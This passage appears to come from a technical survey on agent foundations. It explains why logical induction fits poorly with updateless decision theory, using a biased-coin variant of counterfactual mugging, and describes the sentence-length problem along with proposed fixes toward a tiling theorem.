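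Logical induction avoids that problem, but it doesn't fit updateless decision theory well. An updateless agent acts on its original probabilities, and an inductor's original probabilities are nearly arbitrary, so the agent would have to learn from further thought in the cases where that helps. Demski and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a variant of counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor shows the agent some practice tosses of a biased coin, then tosses it again. On heads it asks for $10. On tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet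 worked out how to make an inductor distinguish between these cases when the evidence comes from its own calculations.

Sentence length is also a problem. A policy for such an agent has to give an action for each complete state of its beliefs, but a sentence that lists all of today's prices is longer than any sentence the inductor prices today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that extends the inductor's beliefs to these long sentences. Martín Soto has suggested also requiring that an inductor that believes something about every number believe it to the same degree about each particular number, even when the sentence is very long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such conditions would give a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.
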